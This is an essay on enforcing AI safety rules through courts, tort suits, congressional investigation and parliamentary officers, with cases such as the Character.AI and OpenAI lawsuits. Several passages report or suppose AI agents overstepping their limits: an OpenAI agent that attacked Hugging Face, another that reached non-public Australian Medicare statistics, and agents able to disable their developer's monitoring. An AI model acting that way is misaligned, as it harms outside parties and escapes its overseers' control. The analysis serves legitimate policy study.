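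In 2011 the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company applied to bury used fuel at Forsmark in copper canisters that would have to isolate it for about 100,000 years. On January 23, 2018, the Swedish radiation safety regulator recommended approval, but the land and environment court in Stockholm told the government the same day that the evidence on copper corrosion was not yet good enough. The company submitted more research, ministers approved the project in January 2022, and the court issued the environmental permit in October 2024.

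This case is good evidence that a court can judge a technical risk. The judges asked for more proof than the specialist regulator had required. Elected ministers still decided the central question of whether Sweden should accept the repository. A similar court for AI could require evidence from a developer before release, when a regulator under political pressure might have approved the model without it.

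The Swedish system works best for projects that can wait. The Forsmark case took 13 years, whereas a frontier developer may release several models in a single year. Swedish businesses have complained for years that permits take too long, and a government inquiry has proposed moving the first decision on a permit from the courts to a new agency.

Tenure also does not stop politicians from getting around a refusal that would do enough economic damage. In July 2021 Sweden's environmental appeals court rejected an application to keep quarrying limestone on the island of Gotland. The applicant, Cementa, made about three-quarters of the country's cement. The judges kept their jobs, but within months parliament passed a special law that let the government grant a temporary permit. A court that blocked a widely used AI model could expect a similar response.

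### Would a specialist AI court be easier to capture?

In 1910 the US Congress created a specialist court for one powerful industry. The Commerce Court had five judges, who reviewed federal orders on railroad rates. Supporters expected quicker and more consistent decisions. The court soon gained a reputation for siding with the railroads, and the Supreme Court reversed many of its rulings.

Robert Archbald, a judge on the Commerce Court, had also used his position to seek favorable coal deals from railroads with business before the court. The Senate convicted and removed him in January 1913. Congress abolished the court at the end of that year. The Constitution did not prevent this, but it gave the remaining judges life tenure, so they moved to other federal courts.

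Specialist courts could plausibly be easy to capture, although one corrupt judge on the Commerce Court, which lasted less than three years, doesn't prove it. A company that wants friendlier judges has little hope of changing the whole federal judiciary, but on a five-member court it needs only three. AI developers would also care far more than most voters about who filled those seats. Even honest specialist judges can come to share the outlook of the lawyers and experts they meet in every case.

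One argument for specialist judges is that they would gain more experience with AI safety cases. The United States has more than 600 federal trial judges. If they shared ten AI safety cases a year equally, each would hear one about every 60 years. Five specialist judges would each hear two a year, enough to remember how earlier tests had failed and to notice when a company's expert contradicted her earlier testimony.

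Rotation could preserve some of this knowledge while making capture harder. The court that approves American intelligence surveillance consists of 11 ordinary federal judges, who serve on it for up to seven years and can't be reappointed. An AI court could work the same way. Its members would already have life tenure as federal judges, which would avoid the question *Slaughter* left open about whether judges on bodies such as the Tax Court are protected from removal. But the Chief Justice alone picks the surveillance court's members, and giving one person that power over an AI court would create another target for influence.

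### Missing cases, slow trials and hired experts

American courts are better at restraining an overzealous regulator than at making a passive one act. They depend on others to bring them cases, and the law makes some cases much easier to bring. A developer can challenge a safety rule that is too strict, but worried citizens usually can't force an agency to act when it ignores a dangerous model. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

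Cases that do reach court can take so long that the technology changes before they end. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024 and chose remedies in September 2025. By then AI chatbots had changed the market, and Mehta said the parties were asking him to "gaze into a crystal ball". Agencies aren't always faster. The Sun Valley farm's alleged violations date from 2015, and the Labor Department's own judge didn't rule on them until 2019.

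A trial over a skipped biological weapons test would also depend heavily on experts, and in American courts each side normally hires its own. The developer could pay a leading scientist to testify that its other tests were good enough, and the government could hire another to disagree. The developer would have more experts to choose from, because many of the people best qualified to testify work for AI companies or hope to.

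Federal judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, asked four independent scientists to review the evidence that implants caused disease. They reported two years later that they had found no convincing link, which badly weakened claims that juries had sometimes accepted. A judge in an AI case could ask a government institute to repeat a developer's test. She would have to order the developer early on to preserve the original model, because the developer might replace it several times before trial.

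## Private lawsuits after harm

A court can act only when someone brings a case, but anyone a company has harmed can sue it under tort law, the rules on when someone who causes harm must pay for it. The person suing doesn't need an attorney general to decide that the case is worth bringing, and a president can't stop the case by dismissing an official.

The prospect of a lawsuit can change what a company does before anyone is hurt. A developer that expects to pay $10 million for a serious accident has reason to spend up to $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of one. A private plaintiff, like a state, gets discovery and can question executives under oath.

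Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, shows how much a private lawsuit can reveal about a company. He accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which lawyers showed emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages, and two former board members testified about concerns over Sam Altman's truthfulness. The jury then took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The public learned little about AI safety from the trial, because the judge had made clear that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers. Private plaintiffs can also sue for their own reasons, and Musk owns a competing AI company.

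### When lawsuits work better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four things that determine whether lawsuits or regulation control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits seem to work well when a developer understands its models better than the state does, because the developer can choose the cheapest effective precautions, while a regulator might demand the wrong ones. But a developer may not know that its model is dangerous, and the threat of a lawsuit can discourage it from finding out. Suppose a test shows that a model can help design a virus. If the company releases the model anyway, the result becomes evidence against it, whereas without the test its lawyers could say that nobody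 knew. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover these risks. He calls lawsuits alone "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI.

Whether a developer can pay damages depends on how much harm an accident causes. A leading developer could pay for one death or one hacked company, but it could hardly pay for a pandemic.

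A developer could also escape a suit because nobody can trace the harm to its model. Someone planning an attack might use three chatbots and a textbook, or run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, leaving the developer with no record of the conversation. If victims can prove their case only a quarter of the time, the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes.

Lawsuits cost less than regulation when accidents are rare, because nobody pays for a trial until someone is hurt. A regulator has to pay inspectors every year, even if nothing goes wrong. But there are only a few frontier developers, so inspecting them all would be cheap compared with the harm they could cause.

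Three of the four conditions therefore favor regulation for catastrophic risks, and the fourth, knowledge, favors lawsuits less than it first appears to. The conditions favor lawsuits more when harms are common, traceable and small enough that the company can afford to pay for them. Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally best. In his model, a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous each company is sets a moderate standard for all of them, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous ones to exceed it.

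### A company that can't pay for the harm

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected payment by the company | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

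Society would gain $5 billion from a $1 billion precaution, but the company would save only $0.25 billion because it can't lose more than it has. The company therefore skips the precaution. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the company would save only $62.5 million.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had more than $200 billion to lose. The largest developers may have that much. The Los Angeles Times put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026. If a catastrophe would wipe out all of that, halving the chance of it would save shareholders about $4.3 billion in expected losses, enough to justify the precaution. But a catastrophe ten times as large would cost the shareholders no more, so they would have no financial reason to spend extra on preventing it.

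Character Technologies, a much smaller AI company that runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, while facing lawsuits. In its filing, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company was once worth $1 billion but listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company and makes the people suing it share what is left with its other creditors. If the assets sold for $75 million and the company owed 100 families $5 million each, the families would receive at most 15 cents on the dollar.

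### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. After a smaller accident, a court would order compensation for the actual damage and add punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish or deter, based on how likely the same conduct was to cause a catastrophe.

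Suppose the developer in the example also has a 20% chance of a near miss, an accident with the same cause that does only $100 million of damage. A catastrophe would leave $950 billion of harm unpaid, and a 1% chance of that is an expected cost of $9.5 billion. To make the developer bear this cost on average, a court would have to award $47.5 billion after each near miss, because 20% of $47.5 billion is $9.5 billion. If the $1 billion precaution halved the chance of both kinds of accident, it would then save the developer about $5 billion on average, as much as it saves society.

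The July attack on Hugging Face is the kind of accident Weil has in mind. The damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, but a court could ask how likely the same lack of control was to cause far greater harm.

The arithmetic works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil concedes that his plan can deter large accidents only if they are linked to smaller, more likely ones. If an AI system behaved well until it caused a disaster, courts would have no earlier harm to punish.

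A developer might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could stop its agents from attacking outside companies but do nothing about their ability to disable its own monitoring. If that halved the number of near misses, it would save the developer $4.75 billion in expected punitive damages. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and replies that the size of the award should depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of accident also reduces the catastrophic risk. That is sensible in theory, but a jury would have to estimate this effect as well as the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can measure either. Experts already disagree about the chance of catastrophe, and if a jury put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would fall from $47.5 billion to $4.75 billion.

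The US Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. Weil's award in this example would be 475 times the compensation. Limited to nine times, the award would be $900 million, and the developer would again skip the precaution. Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 case in which the justices upheld an award of 526 times the actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But in 2007 the justices ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, who would be nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe.

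### Insurance and strict liability

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising as their models gain dangerous abilities, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the developer in the example had $200 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, the precaution would save it and its insurer a combined $1.25 billion. The insurer could require the precaution or charge more without it. In effect, it would be a private inspector with a financial reason not to be too lenient, whereas an auditor who is too strict loses the client.

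However, insurers would need to be able to judge the risk and pay for the damage. They have centuries of records on fires and shipwrecks but none on AI catastrophes. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion, less than 2% of the harm in the example.

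Weil would also replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims could then win without understanding how a laboratory works. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it gives more weight to what the public gains from a risky activity. Suppose a carefully tested model brings $10 billion in benefits, mostly through new medicines, and causes $3 billion in expected harm. If the developer earns only $2 billion from it, the developer would not release it under strict liability, even though society would be $7 billion better off. Under negligence, a careful developer could release it, but the victims would bear the $3 billion loss.

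He would still make negligence easier to prove in some cases. If a model does something that would be a crime for a person, such as breaking into a company's computers, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Developers would then have more reason to keep good records, which they might need to show that they had taken care.

Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about how much lawsuits can achieve. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors have described tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that lawsuits directly address the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. His argument is strongest where regulators don't know which precautions to require. But punitive damages can't work as he intends unless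 near misses are frequent, courts can estimate rare risks, and the Supreme Court allows the awards.

### The chatbot cases

The leading private suits against AI developers concern individual deaths involving chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. She claimed that the company had released a badly designed product and failed to respond properly when he spoke of harming himself.

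Whether the chatbot was a product mattered because a maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*).

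No jury or appeals court reviewed the question, and other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling. In January 2026 the parties to this case and to four others in New York, Colorado and Texas agreed to settle (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The case had taken about 15 months, which is quick for American litigation, but the settlement terms weren't disclosed.

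Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They said in the complaint that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations and used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service, Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The chat logs OpenAI cited are sealed, so outsiders can't judge its account.

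| Cases | Filed | Harm | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settlement in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | No verdict announced by December 1, 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI | April and September 2026 | School shooting in Canada | In September 2026 OpenAI asked for dismissal of the first seven |
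| Florida State University suits against OpenAI | By October 2026 | Mass shooting in 2025 | In November 2026 OpenAI asked for dismissal |

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This saves money because one judge can rule on questions common to all of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits followed in October, and that the group behind them expects them to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

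Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products long before any verdict. Character.AI announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024, less than two months after Garcia sued, and later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Thubron reports that the Raine case led OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. Bad publicity and pressure from lawmakers probably contributed to these changes too.

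### From individual deaths to mass attacks

The chatbot cases suit the courts unusually well. Each has an identifiable victim, a record of what the chatbot wrote, and a loss that a large company can pay for. Similar cases also arise often enough for judges to develop standards. A catastrophe might have none of these features, so even a complete victory for the Raines would be weak evidence that lawsuits can prevent one.

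The shooting cases are a closer test because the victims weren't the people using the chatbot. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about two dozen. OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged it for gun violence, but did not alert the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. OpenAI says the claims about its decision are false. If the cases go ahead, discovery could show how a developer weighed a specific warning of violence, which published safety frameworks would not reveal.

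The number of dead and injured was below the 50 that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires for a catastrophic risk. Private suits can therefore reach some serious harms that the law leaves out.

The suits over the Florida State University shooting may matter even more for catastrophic misuse. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues it isn't responsible when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would probably argue the same. If judges accept these arguments, developers will have much less to fear from lawsuits over such an attack, however much money they have.

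### Suing before anyone is hurt

The company that skipped its biological weapons test has broken its safety framework but has not injured anyone, so no one can bring an ordinary tort suit against it. People outside government could sue only if a legislature gave them the right to sue over a breach of a statute, known as a private right of action.

SB 53 gives the right to sue only to whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. National Law Review notes that a whistleblower can ask a judge for an immediate order while the case continues. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

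The act doesn't explain why the public has no similar right. A plausible reason is that a dismissed employee has lost a job, which a judge can give back, while millions of people could complain about a missing test without having lost anything measurable because of it.

California has also had trouble with suits by people who had suffered no loss. Until 2004, anyone could sue a business under the Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is now using against OpenAI. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over minor breaches. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property, but did not change the attorney general's power to sue.

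Illinois's 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans shows how expensive a private right to sue can become. It lets people sue even if a violation caused them no other harm. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints. Legislators limited the damages the following year. Companies took the law seriously, but the damages they faced bore little relation to the harm.

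Private suits could also make AI safety frameworks worse. If any competitor or activist could sue over a broken promise, lawyers would advise developers to promise as little as possible. The minimum standards proposed in California would remove much of this problem.

The best argument for a private right to sue is that officials sometimes do nothing. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the group couldn't take the dispute to court. If California Attorney General Rob Bonta decides not to act, no judge will rule on the accusation.

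American environmental law offers a compromise. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must usually give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice before suing. She can't go ahead if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. If she wins, the court can order the polluter to stop, and any penalty goes to the US Treasury. A similar rule for AI would have let the Midas Project ask a judge to interpret OpenAI's framework, while giving people little financial reason to bring weak cases.

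A right to sue over breaches of an AI safety statute would work better in state courts. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people can't sue for damages in federal court over a breach of a statute unless it caused them concrete harm. State courts can set their own rules on who can sue.

Even then, outsiders could sue only over breaches they knew about. The federal False Claims Act deals with a similar problem in government contracting by paying people who expose fraud 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. But 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty is only $300,000, which may not be enough to persuade a well-paid AI researcher to risk her career.

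## What a legislature can enforce by itself

A committee of Congress can question an AI developer that has broken no law and injured no one, as long as its members are considering whether the law should change. By contrast, an attorney general needs a suspected breach before suing, and a private plaintiff usually needs an injury. The US Constitution doesn't mention the power to investigate, but the framers assumed that Congress would investigate as Britain's House of Commons did, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). The Supreme Court upheld the power in 1927, reasoning that lawmakers can't write good laws without information, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

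Congress writes a safety duty that every developer must meet from then on, and an enforcer decides whether a particular developer has met it and what penalty should follow. Keeping these jobs separate makes lawmakers write the rule before they know who will break it, so they can't adjust it later to catch an enemy or spare a donor.

There is still a good case for letting legislators do some of the enforcing. Members of the House face voters every two years, more often than any other federal official. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the heads of almost every federal regulator, but not members of Congress. A committee can therefore investigate a developer he wants to protect, or ask his officials why they have left it alone. If a hearing exposes a gap in the law, the committee's members can also vote to close it.

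The Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to investigate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities*, the Court described this power as broad and as including inquiries into how officials administer existing laws. But the Court also held that Congress is not a court or a police force, and that it may not expose people's affairs merely for the sake of exposure.

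### From a letter to a contempt charge

Suppose a committee hears that an AI company skipped its test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, in order to meet a launch date. The chair would normally begin with a letter asking for the test records. The company can ignore the letter without penalty.

The chair's next step is a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, while Senate committees usually require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. Members of the minority party can't issue one by themselves.

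An executive who lies at a hearing can go to prison. She may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate her, but the company can't withhold its records on that ground. These powers can uncover a great deal, as the House inquiry into Boeing showed.

If the company's chief executive defies the subpoena, the committee can recommend that the full chamber hold him in contempt of Congress. An 1857 law makes defiance a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. But Congress can only refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute (Roll Call, *House committee recommends contempt of Congress for Clintons*, 2026).

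The House's dispute with the billionaire Leon Black closely parallels a case against an AI executive. Black refused to testify or hand over documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Members of both parties supported the contempt resolution, and the House approved it without a formal vote (Boston 25 News' *House holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress over Epstein investigation* (2026)). Despite this agreement, the House had to leave the decision on charges to an official the President can dismiss.

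The Justice Department's record suggests that politics affects whether it prosecutes contempt referrals. In 2024 the House referred Attorney General Merrick Garland for prosecution, and the department he ran declined to charge him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress*. Two former advisers to President Trump, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in prison that year after President Biden's Justice Department prosecuted them. In August 2026 a Senate committee voted to refer Anthony Fauci, a frequent target of Trump's supporters, to a department that Trump controls (WTOP News' *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt for refusing to answer* (2026)). An AI executive on good terms with the President would have much less to fear from a referral than one who had quarreled with him.

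Congress can enforce a subpoena without the Justice Department by asking a judge to order compliance. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee demanded records from Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex, including some for trafficked children. The company refused, the Senate voted 96–0 to sue its chief executive, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016. Backpage closed its adult section hours after the subcommittee published its findings in January 2017. The case is encouraging evidence that senators can force a technology company to hand over records, but getting the court order took ten months.

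Lawsuits to enforce subpoenas against officials can take years. House Democrats subpoenaed the former White House lawyer Don McGahn in April 2019 and questioned him in June 2021, after the president he had served left office. The Congressional Research Service also notes that when the President claims executive privilege, the Justice Department's practice is not to prosecute officials who withhold the information. A committee might therefore struggle to learn what an AI developer had told its regulator.

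Each chamber can also arrest and detain a defiant witness itself, a power known as inherent contempt. The Senate last jailed someone this way in the 1930s, when it sentenced the aviation lawyer William MacCracken to ten days for letting clients remove papers it had demanded. The Supreme Court upheld his punishment in 1935, and no court has abolished the power since. But the whole chamber has to spend time trying the witness, and it must release him when its session ends. Criminal referral was much easier, so Congress stopped using inherent contempt. A House proposal to use it to fine Garland $10,000 a day failed 204–210 in July 2024.

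Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, lists possible ways to improve enforcement, including faster court hearings and an independent office to prosecute contempt (Garvey 2019). *Slaughter* makes that office harder to create, because prosecutors exercise executive power. According to Holland & Knight, most disputes end in negotiation long before anyone tries these remedies. A company that values its reputation may give in early.

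### Control through money, posts and audits

Legislators also control the regulator's budget. They can pay for more model testers, or forbid an agency to spend money enforcing a rule that is still law. In December 2011 Congress barred spending on enforcement of light bulb efficiency standards it had passed four years earlier. Legislators can use the budget to stop enforcement more easily than to start it, because extra money doesn't make an unwilling official open a case.

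A legislature can also use spending bills to demand information. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* cites an estimate that the 2004 spending bill for the Department of Homeland Security required 60 additional reports from the executive branch. Such reports are useful only if someone in Congress reads them.

The Senate also has influence when it confirms senior officials. A senator can ask a nominee how she would treat a developer that skipped a safety test, and vote against her if the answer is poor. Once she takes office, senators can remind her of her promises but can't remove her except through impeachment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Senate would not have even this influence over the Under Secretary for AI Security.

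For routine checking, Congress relies on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, long enough to outlast several presidents. By the GAO's count, agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years, although it can't order them to. The GAO generally has no right to a private company's records unless the company receives federal money, so it could report that an AI regulator was ignoring skipped tests but couldn't go into a laboratory to look for them.

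California's legislature has a similar tool. A joint committee can direct the State Auditor to examine an agency's work. The auditor has access to confidential state records, and could compare the incident reports that developers file under SB 53 with the cases the attorney general brings. Voters would then learn whether the state had ignored serious warnings.

### Why Congress can't decide cases itself

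Congress has tried several times to keep control over how officials apply the law to particular people. The Supreme Court has stopped it for reasons that would also apply to AI.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers of Congress cancel an official's decision without passing a law. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him remain in the United States, but in 1975 the House voted, without debate, to deport him and five others. The Court held that the vote changed Chadha's legal rights and so had to follow the procedure for making a law, which requires both chambers to agree and gives the President a chance to veto.

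Those steps protect individuals by making it harder for a sudden majority to act against them. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result, thought the House had also done a court's job by deciding, without the protections of a trial, that six people didn't meet a legal standard. Justice Byron White dissented, counting nearly 200 laws with legislative vetoes and arguing that Congress needed them to control the huge powers it had given agencies.

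White's argument has some force for AI, where Congress will have to delegate many technical decisions. But under *Chadha*, a clause letting the House block a regulator's approval of a new model would be invalid. Congress could instead make the regulator report each approval 30 days before it takes effect, which would give members time to pass a law blocking it. The President would probably veto that law, though, to defend his own officials.

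*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) prevents Congress from giving enforcement to an official it controls. A deficit-reduction law had directed the Comptroller General to calculate spending cuts that the President then had to make. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court reasoned that an official tends to obey whoever can remove him, so Congress would in effect be carrying out the law through the Comptroller General. White dissented again. Removal required a resolution that the President could veto, so White thought the threat to the official's independence was small.

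The GAO can't become an AI regulator that orders tests and imposes fines. Under *Bowsher*, Congress can't keep the power to dismiss an official who enforces the law, and under *Slaughter*, it can't protect that official from dismissal by the President.

Congress also can't punish a company by name, because the Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are laws that declare particular people guilty and punish them without a trial. After the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, Congress could not pass a law fining OpenAI $1 billion. A trial gives the accused a chance to answer the evidence. Politicians may instead vote for a punishment because the target is unpopular, which Maskin and Tirole would call pandering.

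The ban also applies to the states, and New York has broken it. In February 2000 a steam generator leaked at Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant owned by the utility Con Edison. The state legislature passed a law declaring that the company had failed to take reasonable care and barring it from charging customers for the cost of the outage. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002 because the legislature, even if it was right about the leak, had itself judged the company guilty and punished it.

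A law can still name a company if its purpose is protection. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, and an appeals court upheld the ban because it protected government computers from a plausible threat. A ban on government use of a dangerous AI model might survive for the same reason. A general duty would be more likely to survive, even if it covered only five developers, because it sets a rule for future conduct and lets courts decide who has broken it.

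*Chadha* and *Bowsher* don't bind the states, though many state constitutions contain similar limits. New Jersey's voters amended their state's constitution in 1992 to let the legislature cancel agency rules. A state that wanted closer legislative control of AI safety could do the same.

### The committee that directed atomic energy

For 30 years, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came close to running a safety agency. Congress created it in 1946 to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons and later promoted and licensed civilian reactors. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and almost every bill on atomic energy had to go through it.

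The Congressional Research Service attributes much of the committee's power to information. By law, the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so members heard about plans while they could still change them. The committee averaged about 20 staff when most others were limited to ten. It also guarded its secrets closely. Stuart Symington, a senior senator on both the armed services and foreign relations committees, reportedly couldn't find out where American nuclear weapons were kept overseas until he joined it in 1971.

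From 1951 the committee also used a form of legislative veto. The commission had to submit certain decisions to it, such as sharing restricted data with other countries, and wait 30 days before acting. The threat of a veto was usually enough to get the committee what it wanted. Senators on the committee also used confirmations as leverage. They approved John McCone as head of the commission in 1958 only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it, and he later supported their programs even against the President's budget.

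The committee therefore had the expertise and the independence from the President that most legislative bodies lack. But its members shared what the scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called a "positive sense of mission" to develop nuclear power, and they often pressed the commission to build faster. In 1960 one member, Craig Hosmer, complained that he could no longer tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

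This closeness weakened oversight because the committee was judging policies it had helped to make. Other members of Congress couldn't easily correct it because they knew little about the subject and didn't have the secret files. The committee settled many important questions in private talks with officials, without public debate.

In the early 1970s, more people began to worry about reactor safety, and some of the committee's own members had doubts. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and separated regulation from promotion, but the committee still did both. In 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of most of its power in January 1977, and both chambers abolished it that August.

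A joint committee on AI would face the same temptation. Many members of Congress want American companies to build the most powerful models before Chinese companies do, and a small group with access to all the secrets could come to see its job as helping the American companies. After *Chadha*, the committee couldn't have a veto like the atomic committee's, but it could still demand information early and withhold money.

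### Officers who report to parliament

In a parliamentary system, ministers usually come from the party or coalition that holds a majority in parliament. Committee members from that majority have little reason to embarrass their own leaders. Several parliaments therefore appoint permanent officials who report to parliament instead of to ministers.

Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General serves one ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove him early. A commission made up mostly of MPs examines the budget of his National Audit Office, so the departments he audits can't cut it. He could examine whether the AI Security Institute spends its money well, but he has no power to inspect an AI developer's safety tests.

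New Zealand applies the idea to a technical subject. Its Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, a post created in 1986, can choose what to investigate, demand information and publish the findings, but can't make anyone follow the recommendations. An AI commissioner with the same powers could examine whether a regulator had relied on a weak biological test and report publicly to parliament.

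Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who also reports to parliament, can investigate private companies. The office opened an investigation of ChatGPT in April 2023. But it can't fine a company under Canada's main privacy law for businesses, and an earlier case against Facebook shows how that weakness can delay enforcement. In 2019 the commissioner found that Facebook had broken the law, and the company rejected the finding. The office had to go to court, lost in 2023, and won on appeal only in September 2024.

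A parliament can give such a body the power to punish. Britain's Electoral Commission enforces the rules on political money, and a committee chaired by the Speaker of the House of Commons oversees it. In July 2018 it fined Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, £61,000 for breaking spending rules, while Michael Gove, one of the campaign's leaders, was in the cabinet. A British AI regulator could have the same arrangement, but *Bowsher* would make it very difficult in Washington.

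The arrangement depends on the majority's restraint. In 2022 the British government used its majority to pass a law that let ministers write a policy statement for the Electoral Commission to take into account. The commission objected that this would threaten its independence. A US president can't rewrite a statute so easily, because he may not control Congress.

### What legislators obtained from OpenAI in 2026

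The best-documented legislative hearing of 2026 on an AI safety failure took place in Australia. On June 18, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics in a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but didn't tell the government until September 10, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a publicly listed address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). OpenAI said its agent had not reached any personal health records.

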